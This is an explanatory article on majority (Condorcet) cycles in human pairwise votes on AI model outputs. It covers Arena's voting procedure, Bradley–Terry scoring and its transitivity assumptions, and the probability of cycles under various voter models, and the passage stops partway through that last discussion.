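# Majority cycles in human comparisons of AI model outputs

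## How votes on chatbot answers are collected, and what a majority cycle is

A majority cycle occurs when most people in a group prefer A to B, most prefer B to C, and yet most prefer C to A. It is also called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who described it in 1785. In election theory, A, B and C are candidates, but they can also be chatbots or individual chatbot answers. People who build and rank chatbots collect very large numbers of votes in which a person picks the better of two answers, and they use these votes to compute a score for each chatbot or answer. Scores rank things from best to worst, but a majority cycle has no such order, so if the votes contain cycles, the scores misstate some of the majority preferences.

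### How Arena collects votes

The best-known collection of such votes belongs to Arena, a website where anyone can try AI models for free. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026.

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe their voting procedure in *Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows two models' answers side by side with the models' names hidden. The visitor votes for one answer, or presses "tie" or "both are bad". A visitor who cannot choose yet can keep chatting with both models until a winner emerges. The site reveals the names only after the vote. The team asked for comparisons because so many different people could hardly share one standard for grading answers on an absolute scale, whereas anyone can say which of two answers they prefer.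 The steps in Arena's *How It Works* are still essentially the same, and under a rule in Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts towards the ranking only if the voter cast it while the models were anonymous.

A *decisive vote* is a vote for one of the two answers rather than a tie. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has since March 2026 turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and since May it has counted those votes too. Arena discards battles where the user skips the vote, so all the votes it counts from them are decisive. The prompts in these battles tend to be longer, harder and more often about coding, so the mix of questions behind the leaderboard has shifted.

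The site has also grown. In January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people on more than 50 models. By 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard alone listed 9,241,799 votes and 427 models (Arena, 2026).

One detail of the procedure will matter a great deal for cycles. The person who wrote the prompt is the only person who votes on the two answers to it, so each particular pair of answers receives a single vote. (Arena's video leaderboards were an exception for a while, because other members of a Discord server could vote on the same pair of clips. Arena ended that in March 2026.)

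### Comparing models and comparing answers

A *model-level comparison* pools all the votes between model A and model B, regardless of prompt or voter. An *answer-level comparison* compares two particular answers to the same prompt. Arena's leaderboard is based on model-level comparisons, while the datasets that developers use for training mostly contain answer-level ones.

In outline, developers train a chatbot on votes by first collecting pairs of answers to the same prompt, along with a person's choice between the two. They then fit a *reward model*, a program that takes in a prompt and an answer and returns a number, so that the answer people chose tends to get the higher number. Finally, they adjust the chatbot until its own answers get high numbers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues,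 2026), a survey of the statistics involved, distinguishes reward modelling, where the items compared are prompt–answer pairs, from leaderboards, where they are whole models. A reward model has to score answers nobody has voted on, whereas a leaderboard needs scores only for the models on it.

The pools of voters can differ just as much. Chiang and colleagues compared their Arena data with two datasets that developers have used for training. Anthropic's HH dataset had 338,704 conversations from 143 people, all in one language. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, had 66,497 conversations from 13,500 people, and Arena at that time had 243,329 from 90,051 people in 149 languages. A majority preference in HH is therefore the preference of a fairly small group. The two uses also overlap, since Arena publishes some of its votes and shares some with model developers.

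An answer-level cycle requires three answers to one prompt and enough voters on each of the three pairs to form a majority. Arena's text votes cannot contain one, because each pair of answers gets at most one vote. A model-level cycle requires only a good number of votes on each of three pairs of models. Those votes come from different people asking different things, and perhaps nobody has judged all three pairs, so a cycle among models does not imply that any single person has contradicted themselves.

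### From votes to scores

The *win rate* of A against B is the share of decisive votes between them that went to A. If 60 people chose A and 40 chose B, A's win rate is 60%, and the odds on A are 60 to 40, or 1.5.

*Chatbot Arena* (2023), by LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, set out a new scoring method that counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Splitting ties this way adds the same amount to both models' totals, so it can change the win rate but not which model is ahead. For example, if A gets 50 votes, B gets 30, and 20 people call it a tie, A's win rate is 62.5% without the ties and 60% with them split. Ties can therefore be ignored when determining which model beats which, but not when measuring by how much.

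*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that ranking the models by average win rate does not work, because the average ignores how strong the opponents were and is fair only if every model plays every other. Not all of them do on Arena, where a model withdrawn years ago was never compared with one released this autumn. Among active models, Singh and colleagues found that those from OpenAI or Google could take part in up to 34% of a day's battles, ten times the highest share for a developer such as the Allen Institute for AI. The 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs, so nine million votes would come to about a hundred per pair even if Arena spread them evenly.

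Arena's way round this is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each item $i$ one score $u_i$, and it turns the difference between two scores into a chance of winning:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}$$

Taking the logarithm of the odds makes this simpler still: the log-odds that $i$ beats $j$ are just $u_i - u_j$. Suppose A's score is 1.2 and B's is 0.8. The difference is 0.4, $e^{-0.4}$ is about 0.67, and A's chance is $1/1.67$, or about 60%. Only differences count, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. (The formula also forces log-odds to add up along a chain, from A over B and B over C to A over C. This is *additivity*, and it asks for more than the absence of cycles.)

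Fitting the statistical model means finding the scores that make the votes people cast most probable. For Arena's text leaderboard, this replaces 90,951 separate win rates with 426 free numbers, one fewer than the number of AI models because the starting point of the scale is arbitrary. The fitted scores also predict a win rate for two AI models that were never compared directly, using the opponents they have in common.

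Until December 2023, Arena used Elo ratings, the chess system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. LMSYS then switched to fitting all the votes at once, because the full history of votes was available and most models, unlike chess players, stay the same. This gave steadier ratings. The published numbers still look like chess ratings because Arena multiplies the fitted scores by 400 and adds 1,000, as Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. This rescaling doesn't affect the predictions.

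If the current scores follow the usual chess convention, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, they are easy to read:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_i - s_j)/400}}$$

On 22 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text leaderboard with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was fifth with 1,507. A 20-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 53%. Against the model in fifteenth place, 34 points behind, the leader's win rate is 55%. These figures suggest that votes between the leading models split almost evenly. Against Granite 4.1 8B, a small and cheap model with 1,305 points, the leader's win rate is 78%.

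Since July 2025 Arena has adjusted the basic fit by giving less weight to votes from pairings that occur often, so that heavily sampled models do not dominate. The fit can also include terms for factors other than model quality, such as an answer's style or the advantage that answers on the left had in direct-chat battles. Anyone can rerun the calculation with LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source package behind the leaderboards. Arena shows a rank beside each score, along with a "rank spread", the best and worst ranks the model could hold given the confidence intervals around all the scores.

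Chiang and colleagues point out that their method gives usable intervals even when the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong. In that case, the intervals describe the uncertainty about the best-fitting scores. A narrow interval means that more votes would hardly move the score, but it isn't evidence that the scores reproduce which model beats which.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

An item A *beats* an item B if A's win rate against B is above 50%. The *majority relation* records which item most votes favour in each pair. It ignores margins, so 51% and 90% count alike, and it has no entry for a pair with no votes. An item that beats every other item is the *Condorcet winner*. There can be at most one, since two of them would have to beat each other.

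There may also be none. The smallest example takes three voters and three options:

- Voter 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Voter 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Voter 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Each voter is perfectly consistent, with a first, a second and a third choice. Now let them vote on one pair at a time.

| Pair | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A wins 2–1 |
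| B or C | B | B | C | B wins 2–1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C wins 2–1 |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, though no single voter holds all three of these preferences. The cycle appears because each majority is made up of different people. Voters 1 and 3 put A over B, voters 1 and 2 put B over C, and voters 2 and 3 put C over A. If each voter were replaced by a million people with the same ranking, the results would be the same, each by two to one.

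A majority cycle can include more than three items, but if every pair has a winner, any longer cycle implies a cycle of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do. The same argument shortens any longer cycle step by step until three items remain. When every pair has a winner, the lack of a Condorcet winner also guarantees a cycle. Every item then loses to some other item, so a path that starts anywhere and keeps moving to an item that beats the current one never ends. With finitely many items, it must return to one it has already visited. A leaderboard with a Condorcet winner can still contain cycles, because three models below the winner can form one.

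Cycles matter because no ranking can agree with every majority in a cycle. Three models can be ranked in six orders, and in the example every order places some model above one that most voters prefer to it. A leaderboard that lists A first, B second and C third, for instance, ranks A above C even though most voters prefer C to A. A developer who picks a winner by elimination has a similar problem, because the model that enters last always wins. If A meets B first, C wins; if B meets C first, A wins; and if C meets A first, B wins.

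A Bradley–Terry fit cannot reproduce this pattern, since A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Fang and colleagues give rock–paper–scissors as the standard case in which no set of scores matches the true preferences. The fitting procedure still returns scores. In the example, each option has won three of its six votes, so all three get the same score, and the predicted win rate for every pair is 50%, but the actual rate is 67%. Three options that voters could not tell apart would also get equal scores, so distinguishing that case from a cycle requires looking at the votes on each pair.

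## What Bradley–Terry assumes beyond the absence of cycles

No set of scores can match the majorities in a cycle, but a Bradley–Terry fit can also go wrong on votes that contain no cycle. Suppose three chatbots get these results from a large number of decisive votes:

- A beats B with 60%.
- B beats C with 60%.
- A beats C with 52%.

The majorities rank A first, B second and C third, so A is the Condorcet winner. The figures above can also arise when every voter has a consistent ranking. For example, they would result if, among 100 people, 52 ranked the chatbots A > B > C, 32 ranked them C > B > A, 8 ranked them B > C > A, and 8 ranked them C > A > B.

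The Bradley–Terry model still cannot reproduce those figures, because it assumes that log-odds add. The 60% win rates of A over B and B over C each correspond to log-odds of 0.41, so A's log-odds over C would have to be about 0.8, a win rate of 69%. Voters preferred A to C 52% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.08.

The fitting software returns scores anyway. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, it gives A 0.16, B 0 and C −0.16. On the Elo scale used in chess, that puts A about 28 points above B, and B about 28 points above C.

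| Pair | Win rate in the votes | Win rate from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 54% |
| B over C | 60% | 54% |
| A over C | 52% | 58% |

The Bradley–Terry scores rank the models correctly but get the margins wrong. They imply that A beats C more often than it beats B, but in the votes A beats B more often.

*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures this kind of misfit as the gap between the true log-odds and the Bradley–Terry log-odds. It doesn't use percentages because they mislead near the ends of the scale. A gain of 9.9 percentage points raises the odds from 1 to about 1.5 if it starts at 50%, but from 9 to 999 if it starts at 90%. The choice of scale hardly matters for evenly matched chatbots, because log-odds near 50% are almost proportional to the margin over 50%. Bradley–Terry therefore roughly adds the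 margins in this range. If A beats B 53% of the time and B beats C 53% of the time, it predicts that A beats C about 56% of the time.

### The ladder of transitivity conditions

Statisticians have names for the steps between "no majority cycle" and "Bradley–Terry holds". Write $p_{AB}$ for A's win rate against B, and label any three items so that $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least ½. The conditions then differ in what they require of $p_{AC}$:

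- *Weak stochastic transitivity*: $p_{AC} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$
- *Moderate stochastic transitivity*: $p_{AC} \ge \min(p_{AB}, p_{BC})$
- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: $p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB}, p_{BC})$
- *Additivity*: $\ln\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} = \ln\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} + \ln\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}$

("Stochastic" only means that the conditions are about probabilities of winning.) The three inequalities appear in this form in the review *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012). Additivity is a different sort of demand, since it allows only one value of $p_{AC}$. To see the steps separately, keep A's win rate over B at 60% and B's over C at 70%, and vary only A's win rate over C:

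| A over C | Strongest condition met | Next condition, and what it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | none (C beats A, so there is a majority cycle) | weak: at least 50% |
| 55% | weak | moderate: at least 60% |
| 65% | moderate | strong: at least 70% |
| 72% | strong | additivity: exactly 77.8% |
| 77.8% | additivity | |

Like the 55% row, the 60/60/52 example has no cycle but fails the moderate condition, which requires at least 60% where the example has 52%.

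*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) points out that the weak condition holds exactly when the preference relation is transitive. For votes, that relation is the majority relation, so if no pair splits exactly 50–50, the condition is equivalent to having no majority cycle.

The strong condition holds exactly when the items can be ordered so that a higher item does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. *To stay discovered* (2018) includes a proof of this equivalence. This is a demanding requirement for chatbots. If A ranks above B, but B does better than A against some third chatbot, the condition fails even if no majority favors a lower-ranked chatbot over a higher-ranked one. Even so, *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) treats stochastic transitivity as an axiom that a ranking model must respect, and its own models all satisfy the strong form.

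Score-difference models form a class between the strong condition and Bradley–Terry. They give each item one score and turn score differences into win rates, but the curve they use need not be logistic. The best-known alternative to Bradley–Terry is the Thurstone model, which uses the bell curve. In the table's example it would put A's win rate over C at 78.2% instead of 77.8%, and Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the two models usually give very similar fits. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) sets out the whole hierarchy, from narrowest to broadest: Bradley–Terry and Thurstone, score-difference models, the strong condition, the moderate condition, the weak condition, and no assumption at all.

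With three items, any win rates that meet the strong condition also fit a score-difference model, because one can always draw some curve through the three required win rates. With four items, this can fail. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example in which buyers prefer car 1 to car 2 in 75% of comparisons, car 3 to car 4 in 62.5%, car 1 to car 3 in 87.5%, and car 2 to car 4 in 100%. If a single score drives these choices, the gap between cars 1 and 2 is bigger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Adding the gap between cars 2 and 3 to both shows that the gap between cars 1 and 3 must be bigger than the gap between cars 2 and 4. But buyers prefer car 2 to car 4 more consistently than car 1 to car 3, so no curve fits all four win rates.

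In the example, buyers follow a reasonable rule. They take the car that does at least 10 more kilometres per litre, and if neither does, they choose the more comfortable one. Fuel economy therefore decides between cars 2 and 4, which differ by 12 kilometres per litre, but comfort decides between cars 1 and 3, which differ by only 8. One score per car can't represent both fuel economy and comfort.

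The evidence that this happens with real people comes mostly from psychology and economics. Shah and colleagues quote Ballinger and Wilcox (1997), who tested a range of score curves against experimental choices. They rejected all the curves but found that the strong condition usually survived. The curves were therefore a bigger problem than the order, even though cycles get more attention. Whether the same is true of votes on chatbots would have to be tested separately.

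Each rung also affects how much a statistician can learn from sparse votes. Shah and colleagues study the case of one vote per pair. They prove that assuming only the strong condition lets a statistician estimate all the win rates almost as accurately as assuming a score model, although the estimator that achieves this has to search through every possible ordering. Under the moderate or weak condition, no estimator can guarantee much better accuracy than one that assumes nothing. So assuming that there are no majority cycles gives almost no help in estimating win rates for pairs that voters rarely saw.

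### Log-odds around a loop

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives the exact condition for Bradley–Terry scores to exist. Take any loop of pairs that people have compared, go round it, and add up the log-odds of each item over the next. Scores that reproduce every win rate exist exactly when this sum is zero for every loop. For three items, writing $\ell_{AB}$ for the log-odds of A over B, the condition is

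$$\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA} = 0$$

In the 60/60/52 example, the sum is 0.405 + 0.405 − 0.080 = 0.73. (The last term is negative because $\ell_{CA} = -\ell_{AC}$.)

If scores exist, each log-odds is a difference of two scores. Around a loop, every score is added once and subtracted once, so the log-odds sum to zero. Conversely, if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop, we can give any one item a score of zero and give every other item the sum of the log-odds along a path from it to that item. Any two paths give the same score, because otherwise going out along one and back along the other would make a loop with a nonzero sum. The scores are therefore well defined, and they reproduce every win rate. Xing's result requires that the compared pairs link all the items together and that no win rate is exactly 0% or 100%, since those have infinite log-odds.

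Hamilton and colleagues trace the idea that odds should multiply along a chain to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed it in 1955. They also describe a 1965 version by Luce and Suppes, which considers one vote drawn at random from each of the three pairs. Bradley–Terry allows these votes to form a circle by chance, but it requires the two directions of the circle to be equally likely. The 60/60/52 example violates this requirement, because the chance of A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.48, or 17.3%, while the chance of the reverse is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.52, or 8.3%.

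In 1983, Jech gave another argument for the rule, for the case where A and C never meet and can be compared only through B. He counts A as the winner if A beats B and B beats C, counts C as the winner if both results go the other way, and ignores the other outcomes. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds on A are 0.36 to 0.16, or 2.25, which is the Bradley–Terry answer of 69%. Jech called this the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". It is also risky for a leaderboard. If Arena never paired A with C, its scores would predict 69% where voters would have given 52%, and the error could not be detected from the votes because they would contain no loop.

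How much a set of votes can reveal therefore depends on which pairs people compared. Bradley–Terry always fits perfectly when the models form a chain, each compared only with the next. It also fits perfectly when each prompt has only two answers and every answer gets its own free score. When people have compared every pair of $n$ items, the loops impose $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ independent conditions. That is one condition for three items and three for four items, and it would be 90,525 for the 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data*, recall that checking every group of three is enough in this complete case. It isn't always enough when some pairs were never compared. For example, four models that met only in a ring (A with B, B with C, C with D, D with A) form a loop of four with no group of three to check.

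A developer can sometimes make the condition hold by design. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider datasets of preferred and rejected answers to the same prompt. Suppose the developer draws the preferred answer from one source and the rejected answer from another, independently of each other. The odds of seeing answer $y$ preferred to $y'$ rather than the reverse are then

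$$\frac{p_+(y)\,p_-(y')}{p_+(y')\,p_-(y)}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the chances that the "good" source and the "bad" source produce an answer. This splits into a factor for $y$ divided by the same factor for $y'$, so Bradley–Terry holds exactly, with the score $\ln(p_+(y)/p_-(y))$. The catch is that such a dataset reflects how the developer labelled the two sources. When people look at two answers and choose, nothing guarantees that the odds split up this way.

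### How much of the log-odds no scores can reproduce

A sum of 0.73 round a loop is hard to interpret on its own. Singh and Davidov split any set of comparisons into a part that scores can reproduce and a remainder made up only of loops. They work with real-valued margins, but the same algebra applies to log-odds. In the 60/60/52 example, the part that scores can reproduce is 0.16 for A over B, 0.16 for B over C, and 0.32 for A over C. The remainder adds 0.24 to each of the first two log-odds and subtracts 0.24 from the third, which leaves 0.08 for A over C.

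The *cyclic share* is the sum of the squared remainders divided by the sum of the squared log-odds. With equal votes on each pair, it is 53% here, yet there is no majority cycle. Singh and Davidov point out that a preference relation can have cyclic components and still be transitive. In their three-item example, a majority cycle appears only when the remainder is more than twice the gap between neighbouring items in the non-cyclic part. For the log-odds of three chatbots, that means a cyclic share above two-thirds.

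With more items, majorities can also cycle when the cyclic share is tiny. Suppose three chatbots beat each other in a circle, each winning 51% of the time, and all three beat a fourth 90% of the time. Scores reproduce the three 90% results perfectly, and those results make up almost all of the variation. The cyclic share is only about 0.03%, but no ranking of the first three agrees with all the majorities among them.

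### When the fitted order contradicts the majorities

The fit got the order right in the 60/60/52 example, but Xing gives a three-item example in which it doesn't. The log-odds of A over B and of A over C both equal a small number $\varepsilon$, and the log-odds of B over C are $5\varepsilon$. Every majority agrees with the order A, B, C, and each pair gets the same number of votes.

Near an even split, a win rate is roughly ½ plus a quarter of the log-odds, which turns the fit into two simple equations. With C's score set at zero, $x$ for A's score and $y$ for B's, they are

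$$2x - y = 2\varepsilon, \qquad 2y - x = 4\varepsilon$$

The solution is $x = \tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ and $y = \tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$, so B comes out above A, although most voters prefer A to B. The approximation isn't to blame, since Xing reports that the exact solution gives the same order when $\varepsilon$ is 0.4. At that value the exact scores are 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B, and the win rates look like this:

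| Pair | Win rate in the votes | Win rate from the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

This happens because every Bradley–Terry fit chooses scores that make each item's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. Say there are 100 votes on each pair. A wins 60 against B and 60 against C, for a total of 120. B wins only 40 against A but 88 against C, for a total of 128. These totals are called *Borda counts*, and *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) notes that under any strictly increasing curve the scores and the predicted totals put items in the same order. B's large margin over C gives it the higher total, and therefore the higher score, despite its loss to A.

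When every pair has the same number of votes and A beats both B and C with 60%, Bradley–Terry ranks B above A once B's win rate over C passes 80%. If A beats both with two-thirds of the votes or more, B can never overtake A. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, had already found the same pattern in games, where the first player narrowly beats the second and the second beats the third by a wide margin. With equal votes per pair, the strong condition rules out this reversal, because A then does at least as well as B against every opponent and so can't have fewer total wins.

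When some pairs get more votes than others, the order depends on how often each pair was compared. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training minimises the average mismatch between true and predicted win rates, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. In Xing's example, B comes first if each pair gets 1,000 votes. If the votes between A and B rise to 1,500, with the same win rates, A comes first. Arena gives less weight to common pairings, which changes the fitted scores, but no weighting lets three scores reproduce these three win rates.

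Putting B first isn't obviously a mistake. Xing calls it one because the example assigns A, B and C true values of 2, 1 and 0, so A is best by construction, and assumes that voters notice some differences more easily than others. Someone who has only the votes doesn't know those values. B wins 64% of its votes against the other two models and A wins 60%, so B is the better choice for a reader who wants the model that does best on average against this field, while A is the better choice for one who wants the model that most people would choose over each alternative. Most people looking at a leaderboard probably assume that the top model meets both criteria.

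Bertrand and colleagues' remedy is to give each item two numbers, which allows a ranking without additivity. When the majorities don't cycle, one can write their formula as

$$\ell_{ij} = v_i v_j (t_i - t_j)$$

where $t$ is a strength and $v$ is a positive multiplier that makes an item's results more or less lopsided. In Xing's example at $\varepsilon = 0.4$, strengths of 2, 1 and 0 with multipliers of 0.2, 2 and 1 reproduce all three log-odds exactly, and A is on top. That is less impressive than it sounds, since with three items two numbers each can fit anything. The better evidence is that the method predicted new match-ups more accurately than Elo on several real games, including chess and StarCraft II.

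### Scores that only have to match the majorities

The loop condition requires scores to reproduce every win rate. A much weaker condition is that the item most voters prefer in each pair has the higher score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses this condition to define a reward model that captures people's preferences. The definition assumes no formula linking scores to win rates, so a 51% majority and a 99% majority impose the same requirement.

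Under this definition, a suitable reward model exists exactly when there is no majority cycle. (The theorem assumes that no pair splits exactly 50–50, which always holds with an odd number of voters.) A cycle rules out such scores for the same reason that it rules out a ranking. Without a cycle, one answer beats all the others and gets the top score, the answer that beats all the remaining ones gets the next score, and so on. The scores 3, 2 and 1 work for both the 60/60/52 votes and Xing's example.

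Liu and colleagues summarise the result by saying that a reward model can represent human preferences if and only if they are free of Condorcet cycles. Their theorem is about whether some reward function exists, and they note that the Bradley–Terry model used in practice is only a special case. So no Bradley–Terry model can represent preferences that contain a cycle, but training one on preferences without a cycle can still produce the wrong ranking. In Xing's example there is no cycle and a suitable reward function exists, but a developer who trains on those votes with the Bradley–Terry formula gets a different function, one that ranks B above A, and more votes in the same proportions won't help.

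Matching the majorities also wouldn't be enough for most uses. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 don't predict any win rates, and they give no information about a pair that voters never compared unless the other majorities happen to settle it. The size of the gaps also matters in training, because a developer adjusts the chatbot to raise its average reward. Whether a chatbot that always gives the middling answer has a higher average than one that gives the best and the worst answers equally often depends on how far apart the three scores are, and the majorities alone don't determine that.

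Liu and colleagues prove that, under particular assumptions about voters, majority cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. Xing's test on Arena votes rejects every set of Bradley–Terry scores, which is evidence against additivity, but votes without any majority cycles could have produced the same result.

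## How many majority cycles to expect before looking at the data

Papers on training chatbots sometimes treat cycles as common. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), for example, say in *REBEL* that their training method can cope with "the intransitive preferences we frequently see in practice". Whether a rate of cycles is high depends on the rate it is compared with. Suppose 4% of all the groups of three models on a leaderboard form a majority cycle. That rate is low if people voting at random would have produced 9%, and high if ordinary sampling error would have produced 0.1%.

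### Voters who rank at random

The usual starting point is *impartial culture*, which assumes that each voter independently draws a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. This is unrealistic, but it is a useful baseline because no option is better than any other, so any cycles arise by chance.

Three voters can rank three options in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, because each voter has six possible rankings. For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, each of the three majorities needs at least two votes, or six in total. A voter with a consistent ranking can supply at most two of these, because anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. So every voter must supply exactly two, and each must vote against the cycle on a different pair. Only the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B do this, and three voters can share them out in six ways. The opposite cycle can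 also arise in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 1 in 18 (5.6%), produce a cycle.

Each voter supports at most two of the three majorities in a cycle, so the three win rates add up to at most 200%. This limits how lopsided a cycle can be, because at least one win rate must be no higher than two-thirds, however many voters there are.

The rate rises with the number of voters. A table in Harrison-Trainor (2020), *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, implies 6.9% for five voters, 8.2% for fifteen, and 8.8% as the number grows without limit.

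The 8.8% takes a little more work. Go round the loop and look at three results: A against B, B against C, and C against A. Each result is either "forward" (the first-named option wins) or "backward". If all three go the same way, there is a cycle. If not, exactly two of them go the same way. Let $q$ be the chance of a cycle and $s$ the chance that any two of the results go the same way. The average number of matching pairs is then $3s$, but it is also $3q + (1 - q)$, so

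$$q = \frac{3s - 1}{2}$$

Of the three rankings that put A above B, only one (A > B > C) also puts B above C, so a voter who prefers A to B also prefers B to C only a third of the time. These two choices have a correlation of −⅓, and so do the vote totals for the two pairs. With many voters the totals follow a normal distribution, which gives $s = \arccos(1/3)/\pi$ (about 0.392) and $q \approx 0.088$. If the three results were independent coin flips, $s$ would be ½ and $q$ would be ¼.

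More options make a cycle more likely. This table, calculated from Harrison-Trainor's figures, gives the chance under impartial culture that there is no Condorcet winner:

| Options | 3 voters | 5 voters | Very many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 13.9% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 25.1% | 31.5% |
| 8 | 27.1% | 33.4% | 41.5% |

With ten options and very many voters, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner is 48.9%. The chance of a cycle anywhere, including among options ranked below a Condorcet winner, is higher. With four options and five voters, it is about 21%, compared with 13.9% for having no Condorcet winner.

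With many voters, the chance that any particular triple of options forms a cycle stays at 8.8% as options are added. But ten options contain 120 triples, so on average 10.5 of them would cycle. The share of prompts with a cycle and the share of triples that cycle therefore need very different baselines, even when both are computed from the same votes.

All these rates assume that the same people judge all three pairs, but on Arena mostly different people judge each pair. If voters had no preference between the models, each majority would be an independent coin flip, and a quarter of all groups of three would cycle no matter how many votes each pair had. Liu and colleagues mention a 1973 analysis by Blin that treats every pair as an independent 50–50 choice, and they call it unrealistic because it ignores that each person has a ranking. That criticism is fair when a panel ranks the same answers,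 but Blin's assumption is more accurate for a site that collects each pair's votes from different people. The baseline for evenly matched models on such a site is therefore 25% rather than 8.8%.

### What a slight shared preference does

The 8.8% figure is sensitive to small changes in how people's rankings are distributed. List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, starts from impartial culture and moves a tiny share of people from one ranking to another, say from C > A > B to A > B > C. A and B are still exactly tied, since both rankings put A above B, but each now beats C slightly. As voters are added, C becomes more and more likely to lose to both, and an option that loses to both of the others can't be part of a cycle of three. The chance of a cycle therefore falls towards zero, however small the change was.

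As the number of voters increases, sampling error grows more slowly than a real lead. Harrison-Trainor notes that under impartial culture the margin between two options is typically around the square root of the number of voters. With 100 voters that is about 10 votes, while a true 51% preference produces an expected lead of only 2, so chance usually decides the result. With 10,000 voters the chance margin is about 100 votes and the expected lead is 200. With a million voters the chance margin is about 1,000 and the expected lead is 20,000.

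The same thing happens when different people vote on each pair. Suppose that in the whole population A beats B with 51%, B beats C with 51%, and A beats C with 52%, which is what the Bradley–Terry model would predict from the first two figures. On the chess scale, the three models are about seven points apart. The chance that a sample of votes contains a cycle is then roughly:

| Votes on each pair | Chance of a cycle |
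|---|---|
| 101 | 23% |
| 1,001 | 12% |
| 10,001 | 0.05% |

With about a hundred votes per pair, a perfectly consistent population produces cycles almost as often as one with no preferences at all.

List also shows that if the slight shift instead favours the three rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B over the other three, the chance of a cycle rises towards 100% as the number of voters grows. For example, if 17.7% of people hold each of those three rankings and 15.7% hold each of the others, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with 51% of the vote. With enough votes, a particular group of three therefore cycles either almost always or almost never, unless the population is tied. List thinks "almost never" is more common, partly because its conditions are easier to meet and partly because cycles are rare in practice.

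*The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) proves that, with three options and a very large number of voters, no population produces cycles more often than impartial culture does, unless the population's own majorities are intransitive.

The proof has two parts. If the population's majorities are transitive and the three options aren't all tied, then either one option beats both of the others or one loses to both. A large sample will reproduce that, so it won't contain a cycle. This leaves only populations in which all three pairs split exactly evenly, and the paper shows that impartial culture has the highest rate among those. For instance, it cites a simulation with 1,000,001 voters in which allowing voters to be indifferent between options cuts the rate from 8.8% to 5.6%. The paper conjectures that the same holds for more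 than three options and gives several supporting arguments, but describes a proof as out of reach.

A low cycle rate is weak evidence for any particular explanation, because almost any departure from random ranking lowers the rate. A rate below 8.8% therefore doesn't show that voters agree about quality or judge along one dimension. Tsetlin and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from a low rate for this reason.

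The theorem also has two limits that matter for chatbots. The first is that it applies to very large samples, and a finite sample can cycle far more often. To adapt an example from the paper, suppose 50.5% of people rank A > B > C, 24.75% rank C > A > B, and 24.75% rank B > C > A. About 75% prefer A to B, about 75% prefer B to C, and 50.5% prefer A to C, so the population's majority order is A > B > C. In a sample of 1,001 people, A will almost always beat B and B will almost always beat C, but C will beat A by chance in about 38% of samples, which creates a cycle. The chance of a cycle is still 16% with 10,001 people and drops to about 0.08% with 100,001.

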